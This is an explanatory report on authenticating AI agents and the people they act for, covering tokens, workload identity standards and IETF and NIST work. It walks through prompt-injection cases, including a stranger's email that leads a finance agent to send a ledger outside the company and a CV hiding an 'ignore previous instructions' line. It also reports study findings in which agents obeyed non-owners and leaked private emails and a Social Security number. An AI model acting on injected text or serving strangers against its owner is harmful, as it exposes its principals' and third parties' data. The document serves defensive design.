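# Verifying whom an AI agent acts for: identity, delegation and limits on what agents may send or do

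## The problem: three questions about every action an agent takes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness feeds it text, picks out the parts of its output that request an action, and executes them, such as a database query, a payment or an email. An agent acts for a principal, which in security engineering means any person, organisation or program to which others can attribute a request. The services that receive an agent's requests need to establish who the principal is and what the principal allowed. Services have had ways to do this for decades, but those ways suit programs whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. Meanwhile, agents have gained many tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026),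 a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only look up information.

Suppose Alice, a finance officer, has an agent that reads her mail, looks up invoices in the accounting system and can send mail from her account. Her employer deployed and configured the agent, so the employer is its operator. One morning, someone emails Alice asking for the supplier ledger to be sent to an address outside the company, supposedly for an audit. The agent processes this email like all her other mail, and it has the tools to carry out the request.

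Whether the ledger should go out depends on three things:

1. Did the instruction come from Alice?
2. Is the program that makes the request her agent?
3. Does the action fall within what she granted?

With an ordinary application, one login largely answers all three questions. Alice signs in, and the requests her browser then sends closely match what she clicked on. With an agent, as Surapani and colleagues point out, planning steps, retrieved documents, output from other tools and model-written arguments can all come between the person's request and the action a service receives. Answering one of the three questions may then no longer answer the others.

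In the ledger case, the program is Alice's agent, and she allowed it to look up invoices and send mail, but she never asked for this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security gaps in multi-agent systems, describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Suppose Alice asks her agent for a list of all employee salaries. The instruction and the agent are both genuine, but Alice has no right to see the payroll database. The agent can reach it only because the operator gave it wide access for administrative jobs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost this example and defines the failure formally. Let R be the set of pairs (party, resource) in which the party may access the resource. The failure occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent uses its own permission to carry out the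 request. Alice cannot grant access she does not have, so the action lies outside her grant even though she asked for it.

A thief can also copy the credential that Alice's agent presents to the accounting system and use it from another machine, a threat that *Delegation Without Trust* lists separately. The credential still covers invoice lookups, but the program using it is not her agent, even if the instruction comes from Alice. If the thief disguised his program as her usual assistant and Alice asked it for an invoice, she would have given the instruction and allowed that kind of lookup, but a stranger's program would carry it out.

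Whether an action falls within Alice's grant depends on whether the grant is what the operator recorded or what Alice had in mind when she switched the agent on. If the operator recorded "may read invoices, may send mail", then mailing the ledger to a stranger is arguably within the recorded grant, which doesn't limit recipients or attachments, but well outside what Alice had in mind. Software can compare an action only with a written grant, so much depends on how detailed that grant is.

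### Identity, permission and acting for another

Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be. It applies to Alice when she logs in and to her agent when it connects to the accounting system. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because each fails in its own way. A service may identify an agent correctly without establishing whether the agent may take a particular action for a particular person.

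*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early framework for agents on this basis. It aims to let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts on behalf of a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. These checks cover the program's identity and the extent of its permissions, but not the individual instruction behind an action. A mail service could confirm all three points about Alice's agent while the agent is sending the ledger to an outsider.

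An agent can act for Alice in two ways that look the same to her but different to the receiver. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls them impersonation and delegation. (OAuth is a widely used family of protocols by which people give applications limited access to their accounts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, maintains it.) Under impersonation, the agent acts as Alice and the receiver cannot tell them apart, so the mail service's log reads "Alice sent the ledger". Under delegation, the agent acts for Alice while both remain identifiable, so the log reads "Alice's agent sent the ledger on her behalf". An impersonating agent's rights can still be narrow, short-lived or good for a single use.

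That loss can matter even without an attack. South and colleagues imagine a physician's diagnostic agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent returns a diagnosis based on the rest, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified it as a text-only agent, it could have requested a human review of the video.

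People often choose impersonation without thinking about it, by giving an agent their password. *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common at work and at home, along with running an agent under the user's own account on their own computer. Either way, the record no longer shows whether the person or the agent took an action, which is awkward in finance or health care, where somebody may later need to prove who took it.

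### Tokens and signatures

When Alice connects her agent to the accounting system, neither she nor the agent should have to send her password with every request. Instead, an authorization server, which verifies users and the programs acting for them, issues an access token. The accounting system accepts this string of characters as proof that somebody granted access. In this example, the accounting system is the resource server, the service that holds the data and checks the token. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading invoices.

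Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket with no name on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that any party in possession of such a token can use it without showing that it also holds a cryptographic key. This is convenient but risky when tokens are left unprotected, as Fisher and Galluzzo note they often are in configuration files and logs.

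A digital signature gives stronger evidence. It uses two mathematically related keys, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret key combines it with a message to compute a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

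A thief can often use a stolen token even if it is signed. Authorization servers typically sign the tokens they issue so that nobody can alter the name or scope inside, but a thief who copies a token copies its signature too. To protect against theft, the agent must also sign when it makes a request, using a secret key to which the authorization server has bound the token. With this protection, which engineers call proof of possession, a copied token is useless to anyone who has not also obtained the key.

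A valid signature of this sort shows that someone or something holding the key signed these bytes, but not why. If Alice's harness signs every request the model produces, it will sign the request that sends the ledger.

### The confused deputy

Engineers met a version of Alice's problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a story he called nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A directory named SYSX held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave it a permission called "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory, SYSX.

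Tymshare's billing information was in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system let it write because it had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every check worked correctly. The operating system identified the right program, and that program had permission to write in SYSX. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to want them there. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the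 debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user lent it their own authority during the run, which it needed to write the debugging output, and its licence gave it authority over SYSX so that it could record statistics. The compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using for a given write. It was a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its own legitimate authority for a person who lacks it. The salary request fits this definition, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* classifies it that way.

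Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two, and files were not the only things that needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references to a resource that also carry the permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for an output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

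### Prompt injection, and why an identity check does not catch it

The mail to Alice's agent is an example of prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its principal. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter's software joins its own instructions and the CV into one text, and the model may act on the candidate's sentence.

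The title of the post refers to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a fragment of a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no comparable separation. It receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, mark the untrusted parts or try to detect attacks, but David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He therefore suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make attacks on a model less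 likely and less damaging. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof, and he says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

The stranger's email changes the agent's job, whereas the name of the billing file was only data to Hardy's compiler and left its job the same. This difference affects the remedy. Capabilities would have helped Tymshare because the compiler's code fixed which file was for statistics and which was for debugging output. Alice's agent could legitimately hold one capability for the ledger and another for sending mail, and the model could still combine them because of a sentence in an email.

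The harness puts the stranger's message into the model's input, next to Alice's instructions. The model then produces a request to look up the ledger. The harness attaches the access token, and the accounting system returns the ledger after verifying that the token is authentic, has not expired and covers the lookup. Next, the model produces a request to send mail with the ledger attached, and the harness attaches the token for the mail service, which is also valid. Both requests carry valid credentials even though the instruction came from the stranger, who never held one. Proof of possession would have stopped the thief with the copied token, but it makes no difference here because the program that holds the key makes the request.

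Surapani and colleagues describe the same thing with two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and here every step is valid, from Alice to her agent and from her agent to the mail service. The other records where each piece of content came from, and it would show that the request for the ledger came from outside the company. An identity check uses only the authority graph. The inbox belongs in both graphs, because the agent needs permission to read it and anyone with Alice's address can send text to it. David C's rule of thumb for judging the possible damage is to ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

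### Where a check can sit

NIST published design tenets for agent identity on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. The information available to these measures depends on where they run.

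An infrastructure check runs outside the agent, before an action takes effect. It may run in an identity system, the resource server, or a gateway, which is a program that the agent's tool calls pass through. The check uses the credential, the operation and its arguments. In the ledger case, the accounting system receives a lookup that resembles any other. A gateway in front of the mail service receives the recipient's address and the attachment, and could compare the address with a list of permitted recipients. Neither ordinarily receives the email that prompted these actions. Surapani and colleagues want the decision to take the content's origin into account, and their description of a tool call has a place for it, alongside the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope and the context. Some other component would have to record that origin and pass it to the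 check.

A system that carries or receives a message or a web request can make a delivery check. In Alice's example, when the stranger's message arrives, her company's mail server has the sender's address and technical evidence about whether the message came from that address's domain. It may well have, since an attacker can write from his own address. When the ledger goes out, the recipient's server receives authentic mail from Alice's company. Neither server has a record of what Alice granted to her agent, or of the tool calls that led to the message.

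An in-agent check is a rule applied by the model or by code in the agent's own process. The check can use the whole history: what Alice asked for, what the stranger wrote, and the action the agent plans to take. David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. Alice's agent would lose access to the ledger when it opened the stranger's mail. Applying the rule requires knowing whose text the model has read, which the harness can track. But the stranger's text is also inside the agent, and if Alice's rule is a sentence in the prompt, the model receives both as parts of one input.

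The same limit can be set in more than one of these places. South and colleagues consider an agent that buys a flight. The user can put a card number and a budget in the prompt, or a booking service can store the card and enforce a spending limit. A budget in the prompt reaches the model but not the booking service. The booking service's limit applies to any charge the agent attempts, but the service has no information about which trip the user wanted.

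## Giving an agent an identity of its own

When an agent signs in with Alice's password, the accounting system can't distinguish it from Alice or from any other program that has her password. The agent needs a name of its own and a way to prove that the name belongs to it. Ordinary server software, such as a payroll job that reads a database every night, has long had the same need. Engineers call such a program a workload. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that executes for a specific purpose and may have several running instances.

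SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used set of specifications for naming workloads and issuing credentials to them. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, WIMSE is standardising SPIFFE's model and adding the protocols that SPIFFE left to each deployment. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the IETF, applies SPIFFE and WIMSE to agents.

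### From a name to a working credential

The operator first assigns the agent a name. For Alice's agent it might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities. The path after it identifies the workload within that domain. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one such identifier per agent. The identifier must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity, because permissions and log entries refer to it. Nobody has verified the name at this stage, and any program could write it in a request.

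When the harness starts on a company server, it asks a provisioning component for a credential. The component needs evidence that the program asking is the invoice agent, and it gets this from the platform that started the program. The operating system can report which program file is running and under which account, and the system that launched the program can report what it launched and where. The operator therefore doesn't have to store a password beside the agent, where a thief could find it. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how cloud and container platforms use similar arrangements so that workloads never manage long-lived secrets directly.

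Engineers call this attestation, and Kasselman and colleagues use the broader term posture assessment. The evidence may include measurements of the software, signed statements from security hardware, records of where the software came from, configuration settings or simply the operator's assertion. The provisioning component checks this evidence against the company's policy. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name the credential carries and how long it lasts. One piece of evidence may be enough for a low-risk deployment, while riskier ones may need several independent pieces. The draft doesn't prescribe a method, so two agents with equally valid credentials may have passed very different tests.

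This evidence leaves out a lot about an AI agent. A measurement of the harness can show that the approved version is running, but evidence about the company's server doesn't cover a model that runs on a provider's machines. It also doesn't cover the stranger's email, which arrives after the measurement and changes no program file.

If the evidence is satisfactory, the component issues a credential, a signed document that ties the agent's name to a public key. The agent's process holds the matching secret key. WIMSE has two credential formats. The Workload Identity Certificate is the type of certificate that websites use, and the Workload Identity Token is a signed text record that can travel inside a request. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues' *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) requires a workload that uses either one to prove that it holds the secret key. SPIFFE also offers the JWT-SVID,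 a short-lived bearer token without this protection, so an agent with a SPIFFE name may have a credential that a thief could use.

When the agent connects, the accounting system verifies the issuer's signature, the expiry time and the proof of possession. It ordinarily trusts that the issuer examined the server properly and doesn't repeat the examination. A service in another company also needs a trustworthy copy of the issuer's public key. Companies now arrange this separately, according to the minutes of the IETF's WIMSE meeting in July 2026. At that meeting, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho proposed a way for a trust domain to publish that information.

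Before the credential expires, the agent asks for a new one and the provisioning component examines the evidence again. If credentials last an hour, a thief who copies the secret key and credential after ten minutes can use them for only fifty more minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. Kasselman and colleagues therefore treat short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. They suggest, but don't require, keeping the key in security hardware, which makes it harder to copy. Renewal does little to stop prompt injection. If the stranger's email redirects Alice's agent at ten o'clock, the same approved harness is still running on the same server at eleven, so the agent gets its new credential.

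### Three ways to prove possession of the key

The most common method is mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS), which identifies the agent while it is connecting to the service. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the agent presents one too, and each side signs data from the exchange that opens the connection. The accounting system can then attribute every request on that connection to the invoice agent. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next connection starts with different data and needs a new signature.

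This stops working when a proxy sits between the two. Many companies route traffic through a gateway that decrypts each request, inspects it and sends it on over a second connection. The agent proves its identity to the gateway, but the gateway opens the connection to the accounting system. It can't reuse the agent's signature, which covers only the first connection, and it can't make a new one without the agent's secret key, so it presents its own certificate. It can add a line stating that the request came from the invoice agent, but the accounting system has to trust the gateway that this is true. This is awkward because a gateway that can read requests is also a natural place to limit what the agent does.

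The other two methods put the proof inside the request, so it remains valid when the connection changes. With HTTP Message Signatures, the agent signs parts of the web request. In the WIMSE version, the signature covers the method (whether the request reads or changes something), the path, a digest of the body and the agent's identity token. A digest is a short value computed from the content, which changes if the content does. A proxy can decrypt and forward the request without invalidating the signature. If the proxy changes a payment from 100 to 1,000 euros, the digest no longer matches and the accounting system can reject the request.

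Kasselman and colleagues point out that the signed "request target" typically includes only the path and query, not the name of the server. If the company runs a test copy and a live copy of its accounting system with identical paths, someone who captures a signed request on the test copy could send it to the live one, and the signature would still be valid. The agent can prevent this by also signing the name of the intended recipient, called the audience. But proxies often rewrite addresses, which breaks any signature that covers them. The July IETF minutes record a fix in which the audience becomes a separate parameter of the signature that survives the rewriting.

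A WIMSE proof token is a small signed record that the agent creates and attaches to a message. It contains the audience, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a digest of the agent's identity token. It may also contain digests of other tokens sent with the request. Kasselman and colleagues note that the format isn't tied to the web and could also be used in message queues and other systems. The contents they list don't include a digest of the message body, so a proof token alone may not reveal that a payment was altered.

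Because both of these proofs travel with the request, anyone who can read the request can copy them. Suppose Alice's agent signs an instruction to pay an invoice, and an attacker finds the complete request in a log. He can send it again without the secret key, and the signature will still be valid. This is called a replay. To prevent it, the accounting system can reject proofs that are more than a minute or so old, are meant for another audience, or have a unique identifier it has already accepted. It has to store each identifier only until the proof expires, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short. With mutual TLS, the connection itself doesn't need these checks, because its signatures are tied to that one live connection.

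Responses have a similar weakness, because an attacker could take a signed response to one request and deliver it as the answer to another. In July, Yaron Sheffer, who presented the signature draft, described a remedy in which the server copies a one-time value from the request into its signed response. Another participant asked whether an attacker could remove the response signature, since it is optional. Sheffer answered that this depends on how each deployment is configured, according to the IETF minutes.

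Attestation evidence can also get lost at a proxy. At the same meeting, Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz proposed carrying it in two new fields of the web request. One participant objected that the evidence has to be tied to the connection and mentioned a known vulnerability of that kind. Reddy replied that a one-time value ties the evidence to the request. The minutes record no agreement.

### The IETF draft on agent authentication

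*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* explains how existing standards fit together and where they leave gaps, and defines almost no new technology. The first version appeared in March 2026 with authors from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity. By July, authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined them. Several of these companies sell identity or access products, so they have an interest in recommending standards they already support, but they also have more experience than most in running them.

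Kasselman and colleagues organise the subject as an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model that a company could implement in one product or across many. The identifier is the bottom layer. The layers above it are, in order, credentials, their provisioning, authentication, authorization, and monitoring and remediation, which means changing an agent's access when its behaviour or circumstances change. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. For example, if provisioning gives the invoice agent's name to the wrong program, authentication that works correctly will still identify that program as the invoice agent. Policy and compliance apply to every layer, but the draft leaves their content to each organisation.

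The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. An API key is a long string that a service gives to a developer, who typically puts it in a configuration file. It is a bearer credential and doesn't identify who is using it, so if three agents share one key, the service can't tell which of them made a request. People also tend to leave keys in place for a long time, because replacing one means finding every program that uses it.

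Some older services accept nothing else, so the draft allows an agent to exchange its main credential for one they accept. AI companies seem to be moving the same way. At a WIMSE meeting in June, participants shared links to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake for workload identity federation (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). This lets a customer's software obtain access by presenting a credential from the customer's own platform. A chair of the group said in July that the three implementations differ.

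Another rule, specific to AI, is that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or those for its tools. A model that had an API key in its input could repeat it in an email if a stranger asked for it in a message. Instead, the model produces only the request to look up an invoice, and the harness adds the credential afterwards. This protects the credential, but it wouldn't have prevented the ledger from being sent outside the company.

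At the June meeting, Sheffer firmly supported taking on the draft, but said the text felt like a "shopping list of standards" and asked whether WIMSE could work alone or would always need OAuth. In July, several people supported adoption, including two of the draft's authors. One participant, recorded in the IETF minutes as Hank, opposed adoption for the time being because he thought the draft conflated definitions.

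The working group had adopted the draft by 9 September, and the IETF's record lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. The July text was the last under the original name. Adoption makes a draft the group's starting point but doesn't mean that the IETF has approved its contents. The underlying specifications are also unfinished. In September the group was still discussing final comments on HTTP signatures and revising the proof token (IETF mailing list, 2026).

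### What a signed Agent Card vouches for

A credential shows which workload is calling, but not what that workload can do. If Alice's agent needs to settle a disputed invoice with a supplier's agent, it must first find that agent and learn how to talk to it. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents from different makers, uses a published file called an Agent Card for this. The card gives the agent's name, provider, network address and skills, and the kinds of authentication it accepts.

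The publisher can sign the card. Alice's agent, or preferably its harness, recomputes the signed content and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the check passes, the holder of the matching secret key signed the card and nobody has altered it since. The check would catch an attacker who replaced the supplier's network address with his own. It works only if Alice's company knows that the key belongs to the supplier, because an attacker can sign a false card with his own key.

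The signature on a card doesn't show that the card's description of the agent is true. A supplier can sign a card that lists "invoice reconciliation" among its agent's skills even if the agent does it badly. The signature also doesn't identify the program that answers at the card's address. Anyone who can read a signed card can copy and present it, so the two agents still need mutual TLS or another proof of possession to verify who is presenting it. A card also gives no evidence that the supplier asked for the particular message its agent sends.

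### Which thing has the name?

Suppose the company runs one invoice program for forty employees, with three copies on different servers. Each employee has an assistant with its own instructions and memory, and Alice's assistant sometimes starts a second agent to read long contracts. The name `invoice-agent` could refer to the program, to one running copy, to Alice's assistant or to everything that works under it.

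WIMSE started with identifying the program. Its architecture defines a workload as something that may have many instances, all of which can share a name. Sharing a name is convenient when the platform starts and stops instances throughout the day, but it makes it hard to block one compromised instance without blocking the others. In IETF's *WIMSE Working Group Meeting* (2025), Arndt Schwenkschuster asked for the architecture to distinguish logical identity from the identity of a specific instance. According to the IETF minutes, Flemming Andreasen asked in November 2025 for the architecture to discuss instances. Joseph Salowey, one of its authors, said that several instances of a workload are still workloads. Andreasen replied that the instances might differ and that the credential needs to show the difference. The July 2026 architecture covers both workloads and instances.

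Companies that host agents for others may need to distinguish between agents more finely. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an opaque identifier and never reuses it, because a new agent with a deleted agent's identifier could inherit permissions granted to the old one, and the logs would not distinguish between the two. The platform signs a statement of the agent's identity, which the agent exchanges for access. The receiving service has to establish trust in the platform's issuer only once, however many agents the platform runs.

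Subagents are harder to identify separately. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that an orchestrator, an agent that starts others and assigns them work, often lets them use its own credentials. Every request then appears to the receiving service to come from the orchestrator. Jeff Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. They might not need to copy it if they run in the same harness as the orchestrator, because the harness holds the key and can sign for all of them. Proof of possession keeps the key from being useful elsewhere, but it doesn't separate the agents inside one process. Aaron Parecki, another co-author, thought existing OAuth techniques could prevent the sharing, according to the IETF minutes.

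In *Defining the layered identity management model for agentic AI*, a presentation from the technology company Thales, Comparin avoids choosing by giving one agent separate logical, service and workload identities, each with its own identifier, credentials and issuer. In the invoice example, Alice's assistant could keep its logical identity while its workload identity changed with the servers. This fits how people use such systems, but somebody has to maintain the links between the identities. A wrong link would attribute one assistant's actions to another.

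None of these choices determines what should happen when the agent itself changes. The operator could replace the model and rewrite its instructions but keep the same SPIFFE name. That may be what the operator wants for access to the invoice database, but someone who approved the old agent after testing it might reasonably want to know that it has changed. If the company assesses the model and its instructions as part of the agent's configuration, its provisioning policy could require fresh approval after such a change.

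### Ordinary workloads or a new kind of identity

Pieter Kasselman, the draft's first author and a chair of WIMSE, told the June meeting that the idea that everything about AI is new is an illusion. He argued that agents are software and that engineers should use what they have before looking for what is missing. Lombardo makes the same case in IDPro's *Assembly Required*. He found that each new proposal for agent identity reinvented token formats and credential management, although standards for both were already in use on a very large scale. He thinks the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap.

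One participant at the July meeting didn't believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would count as one. The objection seems strong, because much of the assurance in SPIFFE comes from a platform that can confirm the identity of programs it started. An agent on an employee's laptop may have no such platform, and a person at home is even less likely to run one. The draft's writers suggested in June that device management software could supply evidence about employees' machines. Justin Richer, the other chair, said one of the trickiest tasks would be to make clear which uses the approach suits.

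Others think agents are different because of how they behave. Ni and Liu (2026), in a draft from Huawei, warn that agents may access resources unpredictably, work across network boundaries and take actions that are hard to trace. A payroll job reads the same tables every night, so an administrator can list them in advance, but Alice's agent may need the contracts folder today and the travel records tomorrow. Ni and Liu propose extending WIMSE to bind an agent's identity to its owner's.

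That difference is real, but it mostly affects what the agent may do after a service has identified it. A signature check works the same way whether a programmer specified the request or a language model generated it. The workload approach therefore looks right for authentication where a managed platform exists. It helps much less with permissions, the part of the draft that Sheffer found unclear.

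*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues published on 5 February 2026, proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to agents. NIST asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents, how their architecture differs from today's collections of small services, and what information an agent's identity needs to include. It also asked whether that identity should persist or last only for one task, as Biometric Update reports in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The standards under consideration were mostly established, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The project deferred cases such as a supplier's agent because it excluded external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future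 of AI security*.

NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said more respondents favoured an evolutionary approach to standards than a revolutionary one. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* doesn't give the proportions. Because respondents chose to take part, the balance shows what interested parties prefer, not how a typical organisation runs its agents. Galluzzo added that standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins such work. NIST now wants baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing delegation.

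In October, NIST followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), whose title uses the same term as the IETF draft. The tenets, as Biometric Update summarised them, give some support to both sides. They include delegation and least privilege, which are old principles, but they also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. That separation is much less useful for a payroll job, because the job doesn't decide what to try.

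The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed agent identity at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November, and it also came up in an exploratory session on tracing agents' delegation and interactions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, found much of the discussion familiar because old, poorly resolved problems were returning at greater speed and scale. She left asking why anyone wants to identify agents. The purpose affects what an identifier should name. An administrator who needs to shut down a faulty copy must know which instance it is, while an accountant who disputes a payment wants to know whose assistant made it.

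### What agents present today

Practice seems to be well behind these designs, though the evidence is thin. The best available figures come from an analysis of over 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Of these servers, the programs that offer the tools, 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. *IETF AIMS*, a developer's blog post by IAMDevBox, reports these figures second-hand. They describe published code, much of which may have few users, rather than a sample of organisations. A company could also put a gateway with stronger checks in front of a server that accepts only a key.

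Other evidence is anecdotal but supports the same conclusion. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, told the June WIMSE meeting that every conversation with large companies included the question of how to authenticate agents. In response to the draft, he asked for specific example deployments.

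## Verifying who is giving the agent instructions

The accounting system can verify the name of Alice's agent, but that doesn't establish who is instructing the agent. A request may arrive through the company's chat, by email, through a web form or from another agent. In each case the model receives text, and anyone can write any name in it, so evidence about the sender has to come from the systems that carried the message.

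### From an account to a person

Suppose Alice writes "List last month's unpaid invoices" to her agent in the company's chat. She signed in that morning with a password and a code from her phone, so the chat service can attribute the message to her account. When the service delivers the message to the harness, it attaches her account's identifier, usually a long number that stays the same for as long as the account exists.

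That number doesn't identify anyone in the accounting system, so the platform that runs the agent has to map it to a user, in this case Alice's entry in the staff directory. The platform needs separate evidence for this mapping. Alice could link the two accounts while signed in to both, or an administrator could enter the link. If the platform maps the account to the wrong user, a stranger can get Alice's access even if every later check works correctly.

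The harness then stores the result in a field that message text can't change. When the model initiates a lookup, the harness uses that field to decide whether Alice may have the data, and it can request an access token that names her.

Alice's account also has a display name to help human readers, but she can change it, and on many services a stranger can choose the same one. A claim in the message itself, such as "this is Alice, writing from my private account", is even weaker evidence of identity because it depends entirely on the writer's honesty.

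The sender's identity is harder to protect inside the model's input. Chat interfaces mark which text comes from the operator and which from the user, but those tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) have only one role for all users. A harness that serves several people therefore has to write their names into the text, for example "Alice: approve the payment", and Bob can type the same characters in his own message. The harness can remove such imitations, and developers can train models to rank instructions by their source, but both methods can miss cases. Code that decides whether to allow a tool call avoids the problem if it reads the verified field and ignores names in the text.

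Other channels supply less evidence. A mail server's evidence about the sender's domain doesn't show which person sent the message. A web form without a login supplies only what the visitor typed. Another agent can prove its own identity with a workload credential, but it may be passing on a request from a person it doesn't identify.

Even a genuine identity can influence a model too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested agents that direct other agents and are shown an identity for each one. Hiding those identities reduced vulnerability in 20 of 24 combinations of harness and measure. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the final harm in every harness, which the paper attributes to their added credibility. These tests used a single model, Minimax-M3, so the effect may differ in other models. A verified name is a sound basis for deciding what a sender may request,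 but it is poor evidence that the sender's messages are correct.

### *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested what happens when people other than the owner give instructions to agents with working accounts and tools. The researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory, tools and a scheduler. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

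Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. It had its own email account and an account on Discord, a group chat service. It could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit the files that held its instructions and memory. Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and kept administrative control. Everyone else was a non-owner. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks and were invited to break the agents in any way they could think of. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the attack failed or the agents behaved better than expected.

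One case tested whether the agents would work for non-owners. A researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to run commands, list directories, and create and transfer files. They carried out most of these requests without involving their owner, even when a request had no stated reason and did not benefit the owner. Another researcher told an agent named Ash that he urgently needed to sort out some lost emails and asked for a list. Ash returned a file with the senders and subjects of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash gave him nine emails, also unrelated to him.

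The agents refused some requests, but mostly decided by whether a request looked harmful. Doug wouldn't arrange a meeting with its owner for a researcher it found suspicious, but it revealed the owner's private email address. In another case, an agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, then disclosed it when he asked for the whole email. Neither requester had to pretend to be the owner. The Discord accounts were available to check, but no rule in the harness restricted commands or mail to the owner's account, so the model had to decide.

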